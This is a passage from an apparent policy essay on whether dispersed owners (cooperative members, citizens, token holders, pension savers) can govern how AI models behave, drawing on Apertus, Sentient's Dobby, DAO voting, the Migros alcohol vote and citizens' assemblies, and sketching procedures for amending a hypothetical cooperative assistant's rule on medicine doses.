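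Members may not need to vote on most questions of this kind. A text-recognition model can copy a document letter by letter, which a linguist may want, or expand abbreviations and modernise the spelling, which a family historian may prefer. Transkribus lets users train their own models on pages they have transcribed, so each project can follow its own rules. This works because one archive's choice does not harm another, whereas one member's rule about dangerous answers could harm others.

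Most people who use Transkribus are not owners, though. When the service passed 40,000 users, READ-COOP had just over 60 members.

### Who wrote the Swiss charter

Swiss public institutions own Apertus, a chatbot model. ETH Zurich and EPFL, the country's two federal institutes of technology, trained it on a national supercomputer and released it in September 2025. The computing would have cost $36 million to $100 million at commercial rates, according to *Rewiring Democracy Now* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026).

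The alignment target for controversial subjects is the Swiss AI Charter, whose eleven articles cover matters such as preventing harm, respecting people's choices and keeping humans in control. According to the technical report *Apertus* (2025), the team developed the charter from Swiss constitutional values, including neutrality and consensus-building. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's three leaders, says in *Democratizing the Foundation for Global Sovereign AI* (2026) that the charter "reflects our current view" of how AI models should behave.

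To apply the charter, the team collected several possible answers to each controversial question. Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, then scored each answer from 1 to 9 for how well it followed the charter, and the team used the scores in training. The team therefore relied on Alibaba's model to interpret principles written by Swiss researchers. For uncontroversial questions, the team used a ready-made scoring model without the charter. A question about medicine doses could have been scored with or without the charter, depending on whether the team had classed it as controversial.

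The team surveyed 163 residents about the charter's articles and counted the answers of the roughly 88 per cent who passed an attention check. Agreement averaged 97.3 per cent excluding neutral answers and about 91 per cent including them. The team took this as evidence that the charter captures shared Swiss values.

That is a generous reading, because the residents were responding to a text the team had already written, and few people would object to an article called "Preventing Harm". The article on educating people without giving licensed professional advice, probably the closest to the dispute over doses, had the least agreement, at 92.6 per cent. Residents also ranked "Resolving Value Conflicts" relatively low in importance, but the dispute over doses is a conflict between two values that nearly everyone accepts, safety and personal choice.

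*Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a Danish national model, distinguishes between consulting citizens and giving them power over the result. The Swiss survey was a consultation. The Apertus team also promised a "democratized process" for refining the charter, with much broader participation, but there is no sign yet that it has begun. EPFL's announcement of the model's next version, *Apertus 1.5* (2026), describes its new image and sound abilities but does not mention the charter. In November 2025 the EPFL AI Center brought 40 citizens together for four days, but they discussed AI in general.

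Swiss voters have no direct way to make the Apertus team work faster. Sanders and Schneier report that the project is largely independent of political institutions "by design", because the scientists want to keep making the decisions about their own work. Unlike citizens of Omaha, who can vote for the people who run their electricity supply, citizens of Zurich cannot vote for anyone who runs Apertus.

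There are arguments for this independence. In a survey for the citizens' assembly, 57 per cent of residents of French-speaking Switzerland trusted universities and research institutes to develop AI responsibly, while only 42 per cent trusted the Swiss authorities to do so. An open process might also attract people who want to sabotage the model. Beltoft and colleagues simulated 1,000 citizens proposing rules to a 50-member committee, made up half of developers and half of randomly chosen citizens. In nearly every run, at least nine-tenths of the adopted rules were harmless as long as no more than 55 per cent of the citizens were trying to insert harmful ones. When developers held three-quarters of the seats, hostile citizens could do almost no damage.

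However, every developer in the simulation was honest, so its results cannot show how to protect citizens from developers who write their own opinions into a charter. Such developers seem at least as likely as a mass of malicious citizens.

### Dobby's 650,000 participants

Sentient, a project that combines AI with cryptocurrency, describes its models as "community-built, community-owned, community-aligned, and community-controlled". Sentient (2025) announced in February that 650,000 people had taken part in a campaign to share ownership of Dobby, its first such model. Participants who showed that they were human and passed an IQ test could get a digital certificate, recorded on a public ledger, with which they could "later claim model ownership". Sentient did not say how many people had received a certificate, and it did not mention a right to vote.

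*Training AI to be Loyal* (Oh, Tyagi and Viswanath, 2025) defines a community-aligned model as one whose values match the consensus of its community. It describes how Sentient trained Dobby to be loyal to "personal freedom, libertarian values, and a pro-crypto stance". Sentient retrained two of Meta's Llama models on material about cryptocurrency and libertarian thought, along with general instructions and safety data. The paper calls this material "community-driven" but does not describe a vote on it.

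The owners may like these values anyway. People who take part in a cryptocurrency campaign are probably friendlier to cryptocurrency than most people, and Hansmann's evidence suggests that owners who resemble each other have fewer disagreements. But many participants may have just wanted a free token that could become valuable, and without a vote we cannot tell how many are libertarians.

Sentient later created a separate token, SENT, which is meant to carry voting rights. The Sentient Foundation, a nonprofit that presents itself as a neutral steward, was still in charge in January 2026, according to indiebuidl's *Sentient Project In‑Depth Research Report* (2026). An undated review by Own Your Mind, a site that rates such projects, describes token voting as planned but not active. Neither source is strong, but there is no known public record of token holders voting on Dobby's behaviour. If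 voting begins, SENT holders may not be the same people who own Dobby.

Sentient said that community input shaped a later model, Dobby Plus, according to CryptoSlate's *Sentient’s AI chatbot Dobby Plus challenges OpenAI with open-source, user-governed AI model*. Such input can be useful, but whoever sorts through it still makes the decision.

### How token holders vote elsewhere

Cryptocurrency projects have used token voting for years, usually with one vote per token. An organisation governed this way by its token holders is called a decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO. The research firm Chainalysis found in 2022 that fewer than 1 per cent of holders had 90 per cent of the voting power across several major DAOs. Rainer Feichtinger and colleagues studied 21 DAOs in *The Hidden Shortcomings of (D)AOs* (2023) and found that in most, fewer than ten participants controlled a majority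 of the votes.

Turnout varies widely. IOTA's *VOTE RESULTS ANNOUNCEMENT* reports that 7.3 per cent of the possible votes counted towards a decision on a proposal about spending from a community fund. Injective (2025) recorded a turnout of 41.5 per cent on a proposal to settle one of its markets, but on Injective, when holders who have entrusted tokens to a network operator do not vote, the operator votes on their behalf. Both figures measure tokens rather than people, so if large holders vote more often than small ones, as they do in companies, the share of people who voted was lower still.

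A few large participants decided a vote on the Solana network in August 2026. The proposal was to make the rate at which new tokens are created fall faster. It needed two-thirds of the votes and got 67 per cent, passing after major network operators, including the exchange Kraken, switched sides, according to FXStreet's *Solana community narrowly approves double disinflation proposal in dramatic governance vote* (2026). A campaigner on Solana, like one at ExxonMobil, may do better to persuade a few intermediaries than thousands of small owners.

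One advantage of token votes over shareholder votes is that software can carry out some of them automatically. When Injective's holders approve the closure of a market, the network can close it without a manager having to act. But engineers would still have to carry out a vote to make a chatbot more frank about medicines.

Even token holders whose votes take effect automatically have found that they need staff. The Ethereum Name Service gives readable names to cryptocurrency addresses. In August 2026, its token holders voted to give a foundation administrative control of a $65 million endowment (The Block, *ENS Foundation takes administrative control of $65 million Endowment following tokenholder vote*, 2026). The foundation has an executive director, employees and a board of five. The token holders kept their authority over the underlying system, but much of the rest of the organization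 now looks like an ordinary company.

### Owning weights that anyone can download

In Hart and Moore's theory, owning an asset means being able to exclude others from it. Apertus's owners deliberately gave up this right. Its licence lets anyone download the weights, change them and use the result commercially. Schlag counted more than 2.7 million downloads by May 2026.

Suppose Swiss voters gained control of the charter and decided that Apertus should answer questions about doses more directly. The universities could train a new version, but they could not change existing copies. For example, the Basel news site Bajour runs Apertus in its own newsroom, and its copy would behave as before until Bajour installed the update. The table compares the owners' powers under the two arrangements.

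| Power | Only the owners hold the weights | Anyone can download the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse access | Yes | Only to the owners' own service and unreleased versions |
| Change the model for everyone | Yes | Only for users who install the update |
| Withdraw a faulty version | Yes | No |
| Charge for use | Yes | Only if the licence allows it and they can enforce it |
| Choose how the next version behaves | Yes | Yes |

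Users can also undo the owners' choices. The Apertus team acknowledges that retraining can remove any safety behaviour from a model with public weights. It therefore filtered out toxic and personal material before training, and left protection against deliberate misuse to the organisations that run the model. The AI ethicist Ning Wang warns in SATW's *Ethics cannot be an afterthought* that Apertus could drift from its values each time somebody adapts it.

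Other groups gain the control that the original owners lose. The invented cooperative could download Apertus and retrain it to follow its members' vote, and no supplier could stop it or change the model later. Members who lost the vote could run their own version, but they would need hardware and engineers and might have to accept a weaker model. Sanders and Schneier compared the first Apertus's performance on standard tests to that of GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT in 2022.

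Sentient hopes to share a model's weights without giving up ownership. To do this, Oh and colleagues train the model to give unusual answers to thousands of secret questions. They call each question and its answer a fingerprint. A business that wants to run the model signs an agreement, puts down a deposit and gets a permission code from Sentient's platform for every query. Testers pose as customers and ask the secret questions. If the model gives a fingerprint answer and the business has no permission code for that query, the business loses money.

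Each secret question works only once, because checking it reveals it. If a business skips the code for a fraction *f* of its queries, the chance that *n* secret questions will catch it is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

A business that cheats on 1 per cent of queries has about a 63 per cent chance of being caught by 100 questions and a 99 per cent chance with 500, so the number of fingerprints matters. Oh and colleagues report that earlier methods could add at most 100 fingerprints, that theirs can add tens of thousands, and that about 4,000 survived an attempt to remove them by retraining.

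This protects the owners' cash-flow rights better than their control rights. It can deter a business that has signed the agreement, but not someone who gets hold of a copy and runs it in private. Oh et al. also concede that targeted retraining easily breaks a model's alignment. Sentient's platform issues the permission codes, so whoever runs the platform can exclude people from the model, and Dobby's owners can do so only if they control the platform.

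### The argument from justice

Philosophers who favour collective ownership of AI have reasons beyond the record of these projects. *Collective ownership of AI* (Furendal, 2024) gives the most systematic account, and uses the term for any change that gives the public or another collective body more control over AI and the value it creates.

Senator Sanders and others argue that AI companies owe something to the people whose work and behaviour they used as training data. Companies could pay an artist for a licence without any change in ownership. Paying everybody else is harder, because one person's data is worth almost nothing alone, and many people agreed to a website's terms before they had heard of training data. Programmers answered each other's questions on Stack Overflow for years before the forum sold AI developers access to their answers.

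Furendal therefore treats the data as a commons that companies have enclosed, much as landowners once fenced off common land. Thomas Paine argued in the 1790s that people who had lost access to the land deserved compensation, and proposed paying it to everyone at 21.

A sceptic can reply that data, unlike land, can be copied by one company and still be left for everybody else. On this view, Furendal says, an AI company is like a hydroelectric plant that lets the stream flow on. He answers that the first companies had a unique opportunity, because the internet is filling up with AI-written text and models trained on it may get worse. This answer looks weaker now that developers routinely and successfully use some AI-generated training data, as Sentient did for Dobby.

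Furendal concedes that the companies could pay any compensation they owe through taxes. But he also argues that if AI replaces workers, governments will collect less income tax to fund public services. They could tax capital instead, but many people see taxes as taking what belongs to somebody else. If citizens owned part of the companies, they would receive dividends as owners. Alaskans' fierce defence of their dividend suggests that Furendal is right about the politics, but it doesn't show that citizens who receive a dividend control anything.

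### The argument from democracy

The political theorist Robert Dahl argued in 1985 that if democracy is justified in governing the state, it must also be justified in governing businesses. Furendal applies this argument to AI, where a few people in a few companies make decisions that affect everyone and that the public never authorised them to make. On this view, people should be able to hold the companies to account even when the companies choose well. Elected governments might therefore run AI companies, or public representatives might sit on their boards.

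Apertus is an awkward case for this argument because public institutions own it, yet its charter came from a small team that voters cannot easily remove. Furendal himself notes that a small elite can abuse collective ownership in an undemocratic state. The argument supports giving the public a way to choose and dismiss the people in charge, which public ownership alone does not provide.

### Whether regulation would be enough

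Democracies control many businesses without owning them. A city can keep restaurant kitchens clean by inspecting them, for example. Regulation can also cover every AI company that does business in a country, whereas the owners of one model control only that model. If the aim is to stop chatbots from giving dangerous advice about medicines, a law seems more useful than a public chatbot that few people use.

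Furendal accepts much of this, and concludes that the faults of private ownership do not necessarily require abandoning it. But regulation mostly limits what companies have decided to do. A law might forbid answers that are likely to cause an overdose, yet leave companies free to refuse every question about doses above the label's limit. An owner could choose among the lawful options, or build something that no company finds profitable.

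His best argument is that AI companies may become too powerful to regulate. They can lobby against laws and threaten to invest in another country, so taxes and safety rules could both fail. Public owners could press the companies from inside to pursue goals other than profit.

But a government too weak to regulate a company is probably also too weak to take it over, or to give it instructions afterwards. Norway's government controls Equinor, yet votes against climate proposals there. The argument better supports acquiring a stake early, while governments can still insist on one.

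Shared ownership also has to be limited to a particular group, which can leave out people the AI affects. Furendal points out that nationalising Silicon Valley's largest companies might give Americans more power, but would leave most of the world's population without any. A cooperative of AI workers would similarly give no vote to the people whose jobs AI replaces.

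## Procedures that could give dispersed owners control

In 2022 the members of Migros, Switzerland's largest retailer, voted on whether to lift its supermarkets' ban on selling alcohol, which dates from 1928. Migros is a federation of ten regional cooperatives with more than two million members. No dispersed owners are known to have voted on how their AI model should behave.

### A reserved vote on the rules

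The ban was in the cooperatives' statutes, so managers could not lift it without the members' approval. *Consumer alcohol policies in Switzerland* (Smith and Liebrenz, 2022) reports a turnout of 29 per cent, about three times the average that Berner and Liang found at American consumer cooperatives. Three-quarters of the 632,000 voters voted to keep the ban. According to the trade magazine Brauwelt, the federation's administration and all ten regional administrations had wanted to lift it.

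Owners could reserve changes to a behaviour document to a vote of their own in the same way, which would stop insiders from changing the rules alone. A cooperative could do this in its articles. A Delaware company would need a charter provision, which the board would have to propose. The main drawbacks are having to run the ballot and wait for the result.

Insiders might still get around the vote. Migros sells alcohol through subsidiaries such as Denner, often close to its own supermarkets. An AI company could similarly release a less cautious model under another name, or move a disputed rule into its internal guidelines. The reserved matter would therefore have to cover those guidelines and every product.

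### Supermajorities and delays

Lifting the Migros ban in any region required two-thirds of the vote there. A supermajority rule protects owners from a small or temporary majority, but it also favours the status quo. At Migros the rule made no difference, because lifting the ban won less than half the vote in every region. In New Hampshire, however, a broadband proposal failed under such a rule although 64 per cent of voters supported it.

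In the invented cooperative with 40,000 members, the supplier set the existing refusal about medicines as a default. Requiring a two-thirds vote to change it would protect something the members never chose. It would be fairer to let a simple majority adopt the first rule and to require a larger majority for later changes.

The cooperative could also wait 30 days between publishing a change and releasing it, to give members time to object. But a delay does little for owners who, like the members of Mountain Equipment Co-op, have no vote when it ends.

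### An elected council with its own staff

Most members cannot follow a model's training from month to month, but an elected council could if it had staff who did not report to the managers. Two analysts, each paid $150,000 a year, would cost the cooperative $7.50 per member annually.

But delegates may not share the members' views. In 2002 Migros moved most decisions from its members to an assembly of elected delegates, and in 2021 a majority of the delegates voted to allow the sale of alcohol, as Swissinfo reports. The assembly's president said that the idea had come from the delegates and not from management, according to The Local's *Swiss retail giant Migros to remain alcohol free after vote* (2022). Migros would probably sell alcohol today if the delegates had been able to decide alone, but the change also needed the members' approval, and they voted against it.

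A council therefore seems better suited to checking whether staff carry out a decision than to choosing between values. The evidence for giving a council its own staff is mostly indirect. The elected directors of Britain's Co-operative Group failed partly because they did not understand what the managers were doing.

### Assemblies drawn by lot

Hart, Landemore and Zingales (2026), in *How to Implement Shareholder Democracy*, propose that an index fund choose an assembly of 150 investors by lot each autumn. They reject elected representatives because few investors would read the candidates' statements. An investor's chance of selection would depend on how much money she had in the fund, but everyone in the assembly would have an equal vote. The assembly would choose its topics during one weekend, spend a month gathering information, and agree on guidelines for the fund's votes during a second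 weekend. At first the fund could overrule the guidelines if it explained its reasons in detail. Investors who wanted to vote for themselves could opt out.

Having a smaller group vote addresses the main reason small owners stay uninformed, which is that one vote is unlikely to decide the result. If each person is equally likely to vote either way, one vote has about a 6.5 per cent chance of deciding the result among 150 voters, compared with 0.4 per cent among 40,000. The higher chance makes it worth learning about the subject.

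Hart and colleagues estimate that two weekends of in-person meetings would cost about $1.1 million. That is less than $1 for every $1 million in a large Vanguard fund, but $27.50 for each of the cooperative's members. Meeting online would reduce the participants' pay and expenses to $120,000, or $3 per member, not including the cost of organising the meetings.

A small assembly can also vote against the majority of investors by chance. A proposal that 49 per cent of investors support would win a simple majority in an assembly of 150 more than a third of the time. Hart and colleagues therefore suggest a threshold of 60 per cent, which such a proposal would reach less than 1 per cent of the time.

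### What happened when pension funds tried it

Pensioenfonds Detailhandel, a Dutch pension fund for shop workers, has about a million members, who cannot move to another fund or choose how it invests their money. In early 2024, the fund held an assembly. It invited 20,000 members and offered €360, travel expenses and child care. 154 replied that they were interested, and 49 attended.

The participants met for three days, questioned experts and made 49 recommendations. Bauer, Cooper and colleagues surveyed them before and after (*Investor Democracy*, 2026). The share with no opinion on how much the fund should invest sustainably fell from 66.7 to 16.3 per cent. The share willing to accept lower returns for a social or environmental benefit hardly changed, from 55.8 to 53.5 per cent. The meetings seem to have helped people work out what they thought without changing their values.

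One recommendation was to raise "impact investments", mostly loans to projects with a social or environmental aim, from 1 to 10 per cent of the fund. It passed with 52.4 per cent. The board thought 10 per cent was too risky, so it asked all members to choose between stopping these investments, keeping them at 1 per cent, and raising them to 2 to 5 per cent. It promised to carry out the most popular choice.

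The vote took place in May and June 2025, more than a year after the assembly. Nearly 13,700 people completed it, including 6.1 per cent of those the fund emailed. Respondents were on average 17 years older than the membership, so the researchers adjusted the results for age, income and other differences. In the adjusted results, 41.5 per cent wanted the fund to increase these investments, 31.3 per cent wanted no change, 13.2 per cent wanted it to stop, and the rest had no opinion. The fund is now increasing the investments.

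This is good evidence that ordinary owners can change what an institution does with their money. But the assembly could only recommend the change, and a binding vote was needed to require it.

Nest, a British pension fund with 14 million members, brought 52 of them together over two weekends in early 2026, according to Corporate Adviser. The pensions magazine IPE reports that they made 37 recommendations and wanted a continuing role, perhaps through a member council linked to the board. The recommendations are advisory, and Nest promised a full response later in the year. Meta held a similar forum on generative AI in 2023, but its 1,545 participants represented the public in four countries rather than Meta's shareholders.

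### Trustees with a right to information

Owners could also choose a trustee or director with a legal right to see internal guidelines, training criteria, incident reports and the record of who changed the model. She could then check rules that never appear in the published document. Someone would have to pay her salary, and there would be some risk of leaks. She would also have to keep some of what she learned secret, so the owners would sometimes have to take her word that she had found no problems.

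There is little evidence for this. Many British pension schemes have trustees nominated by members. But in August 2026 the association that represents these trustees complained that members' voices are "almost silent" in schemes that do not guarantee a pension (Professional Pensions, *AMNT calls for mandatory member representation on scheme boards*, 2026). The association has an interest in creating more seats for member-nominated trustees. A trustee without technical help might also miss the important line in a training file.

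### Audits against the approved document

Chan notes in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that a developer might respond to public input by changing its model spec but not its model. An outside audit could detect this.

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is a largely automated audit of whether AI models follow their developers' rules. One model wrote questions to test each rule, the model under test answered them, and a third model judged whether each answer followed the rule. The audit used 20 questions for each of 118 rules in documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. With each company's own model as the judge, Anthropic's model was judged to follow its document about 82 per cent of the time, OpenAI's 76 per cent and Google's 64 per cent.

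Later models follow their constitutions much better. In *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?*, an AI agent put models in difficult situations. The rate of violations fell from 15.0 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 to 2.0 per cent for Sonnet 4.6, and from 11.7 per cent for GPT-4o to 3.6 per cent for GPT-5.2.

The reliability of these scores depends on the rules and the judge. One OpenAI rule required models to help prevent imminent harm, but only with generic advice and a disclaimer. The judges marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR, which could save a life. A badly worded rule about medicine doses could also lead judges to mark down helpful answers. Such wording is common. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) found thousands of cases in which a model specification contradicted itself or allowed different readings.

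OpenAI has its own test suite, which Guo and Wolfe describe in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (2026), but owners need an auditor whom the managers did not choose. Asking a model questions is easy but may not reveal a hidden aim. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) therefore recommends giving auditors "deep, secure access" to information that companies do not publish.

### Leaving with a copy

Owners who lose every vote could still have a right to leave with their data, or even with a copy of the model. This right would protect a minority from being trapped and give managers a reason to listen, since members might otherwise leave.

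Cryptocurrency projects provide the best precedent. In 2020 an entrepreneur bought the company behind Steem, a social network with its own currency. Exchanges then helped him take control of the network by voting with their customers' tokens. Many users copied the software and records to a new network, Hive, which excluded his tokens.

A copy of an AI model is less useful to someone without computers and engineers, and anyone with a copy could remove the safety training. A right to copy the weights therefore makes sense only for models that would be safe to publish. If a cooperative rents its model, members could at least take their conversations, the assistant's instructions and the test questions to another supplier.

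### One amendment from start to finish

Suppose the cooperative has replaced its supplier's model with an open one that it runs and can retrain. Four hundred members petition for more frank answers about medicines, and the cooperative draws an assembly of 150 by lot.

If the assembly were a true random sample, a poll on its first morning would estimate the membership's opinion to within about 8 percentage points, because

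1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 150) ≈ 0.08.

Support of 60 per cent in the assembly would suggest support of between 52 and 68 per cent among all members. A group that makes up 2 per cent of the members, such as 800 people who care for someone in chronic pain, would have about a 5 per cent chance (0.98^150) of having nobody in the assembly. The organisers could reserve seats for such groups, but only for those they had thought of in advance.

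Self-selection is a bigger problem than chance. At the Dutch fund's response rate, inviting all 40,000 members would produce only about 308 volunteers for the 150 seats. Those volunteers may differ from other members, and the 8-point margin does not account for such differences. Participants' opinions may also change as they learn more. In a survey on the last day of the Dutch assembly, 85 per cent of participants wanted more impact investing, about twice the share among voters a year later. The full membership therefore needs to ratify the proposal.

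After hearing from pharmacists, nurses and a poisons specialist, the assembly proposes that the assistant should tell users what is known about doses above those on the label, including where harm begins. The rule excludes users who seem to be under 18 or at risk of suicide. The assembly adds 40 worked examples, because a short rule would leave too much to the judgment of the people who grade the model's answers.

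The ballot gives members only two options, the proposal and the current rule, so majority preferences cannot form a cycle. Of the 4,000 who vote, 2,600 support the change. If the bylaws required 4,000 members to take part, the 1,400 opponents could have defeated the proposal by not voting. The cooperative avoids this by requiring at least 2,000 votes in favour instead of a minimum turnout.

Engineers then turn the rule and examples into grading criteria and retrain the model. An auditor tests the assistant with 1,000 questions that the engineers have not seen, 500 it should answer and 500 it should refuse. Suppose it answers 480 of the first group and refuses all of the second. The true rate of dangerous answers could still be as high as about 3/500, or 0.6 per cent. If the assistant receives 10,000 questions a year that it should refuse, it could give up to about 60 dangerous answers. The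 members should decide before the audit how many they can tolerate, because otherwise the staff will decide afterwards.

Finally, the auditor publishes the results and records the model's checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The auditor can return unannounced to check that the cooperative is still running the same version.

| Step | Rough time | Who could block or distort it | Safeguard |
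|---|---|---|---|
| Petition | 1 month | The board, by raising the number of signatures or ruling out the subject | Put both rules in the articles |
| Assembly | 3 months | Organisers who pick the speakers; volunteers with strong views | Let the assembly pick speakers; publish how it differs from the membership |
| Ratification | 1 month | Whoever words the ballot; a board that votes blank proxies | Let the assembly approve the wording; ban blank proxies |
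| Training | 2 months | Engineers and graders | Show the criteria to the council's staff before training |
| Audit | 1 month | Managers who choose the auditor or limit its access | Let the council hire the auditor; have pharmacists check the judge's verdicts |
| Publication | Days | Managers who hide failures or later replace the model | Let the auditor publish directly and return unannounced |

The process takes about eight months. That is reasonable for a rule that may last for years, but the cooperative could use it for only a few questions.

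### Whether owners know enough

Most owners know little about pharmacology or machine learning, but Hart and colleagues argue that experts should be "on tap, and not on top", advising owners rather than deciding for them. A pharmacist can explain the dose at which a drug damages the liver, but she has no special authority on whether adults should be able to find out that dose.

This argument is convincing when the dispute is about values, but weaker when nobody knows the relevant facts, such as whether people the assistant refuses to help find worse advice elsewhere. An assembly would have to guess at the answer, but so would the staff. The assembly could adopt a rule for six months and ask for evidence before making it permanent.

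### Urgent fixes

If a new version starts recommending fatal doses, staff must be able to change the model within hours rather than wait eight months. The cooperative could make such changes lapse after 60 days unless the council extends them, and after six months unless the members approve them.

This power should also allow changes that make the assistant less cautious, because an assistant that suddenly refused to explain CPR would need fixing just as quickly.

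Staff might treat ordinary changes as emergencies. Expiry dates offer little protection if renewal is easy. American presidents have kept a national emergency over Iran in force since 1979 by renewing it every year. The staff should therefore have to publish each emergency change promptly, and the council should be able to extend it only once.

### Majorities that vote for harm to outsiders

Better procedures for owners do not protect anyone else. Suppose the members could allow their assistant to write fake reviews for their small businesses. This would be worth $5 a year to each member, or $200,000 in total, and would cost outsiders $300,000. In Hart and Zingales's model of voting, a member whose share of the harm is $7.50 votes against the reviews only if

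7.5λ > 5,

which means that λ, the weight she gives to the harm, must be more than 2/3. If most members have a λ of 0.6, they will approve a rule that does more harm than good, and a perfectly run assembly, ballot and audit would make sure that the assistant followed it.

Hart and colleagues are more optimistic about investors, because a small investor loses almost nothing by voting for the common good. The Migros vote gives this view some support. The Swiss Blue Cross, a charity, had argued that shops without alcohol are safer for people recovering from addiction, and the members voted to keep the shops alcohol-free. But they could still buy wine at Denner, so they gave up little. Smith and Liebrenz add that many members may simply have liked the tradition. The cooperative's members have more to lose from a generous vote, because they use the assistant themselves.

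Owners should therefore be unable to override some limits by vote. Laws against fraud and dangerous products already set some of them. The cooperative could put others in its articles and let an independent reviewer suspend a change that seemed likely to hurt non-members. It could also invite some of the people affected to speak at the assembly.

These limits take power away from the owners, and somebody has to interpret them, but I still expect them to be worth having. They don't justify leaving control with insiders, who can also profit from harming outsiders, so the same limits should bind whoever controls the model.

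### Who writes the question

The Dutch vote shows how much power remains with the people who prepare a ballot. The assembly had asked for 10 per cent, but members could not vote for more than 5. Before voting, some members learned that 85 per cent of the assembly's participants wanted more impact investing. That figure came from the survey, and the proposal for 10 per cent had won only 52.4 per cent. Bauer and colleagues found that learning the 85 per cent figure raised support by 8.6 percentage points. The effect was about the same among members who were told only that the figure came from a short survey of their peers, so voters seem to have given little extra weight to the three days of discussion.

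The cooperative can reduce this power by letting the assembly choose its own topics and approve the final wording. Hart and colleagues also want the assembly to set its agenda only after the draw, so campaigners cannot volunteer because of a particular subject. Both sides should be able to put a short statement on the ballot. Staff would still tell the assembly what is technically possible, so the assembly should be able to ask an outside engineer for a second opinion.

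### What staff should decide

Members should vote on a rule when they still disagree about what they want after learning the facts, the rule affects many people, and the decision can wait. The rule about medicine doses meets all three conditions.

Staff should keep decisions about training methods, security, software faults and the tone of ordinary answers. They should also design the filters that detect attempts to trick the assistant, because publishing the details for a vote would help attackers. Staff will also have to interpret the members' rule in cases nobody foresaw, such as a veterinary nurse who asks about a dose for a horse. They could record these interpretations and give the council a list every three months, so that the council can send the disputed ones to the next assembly.
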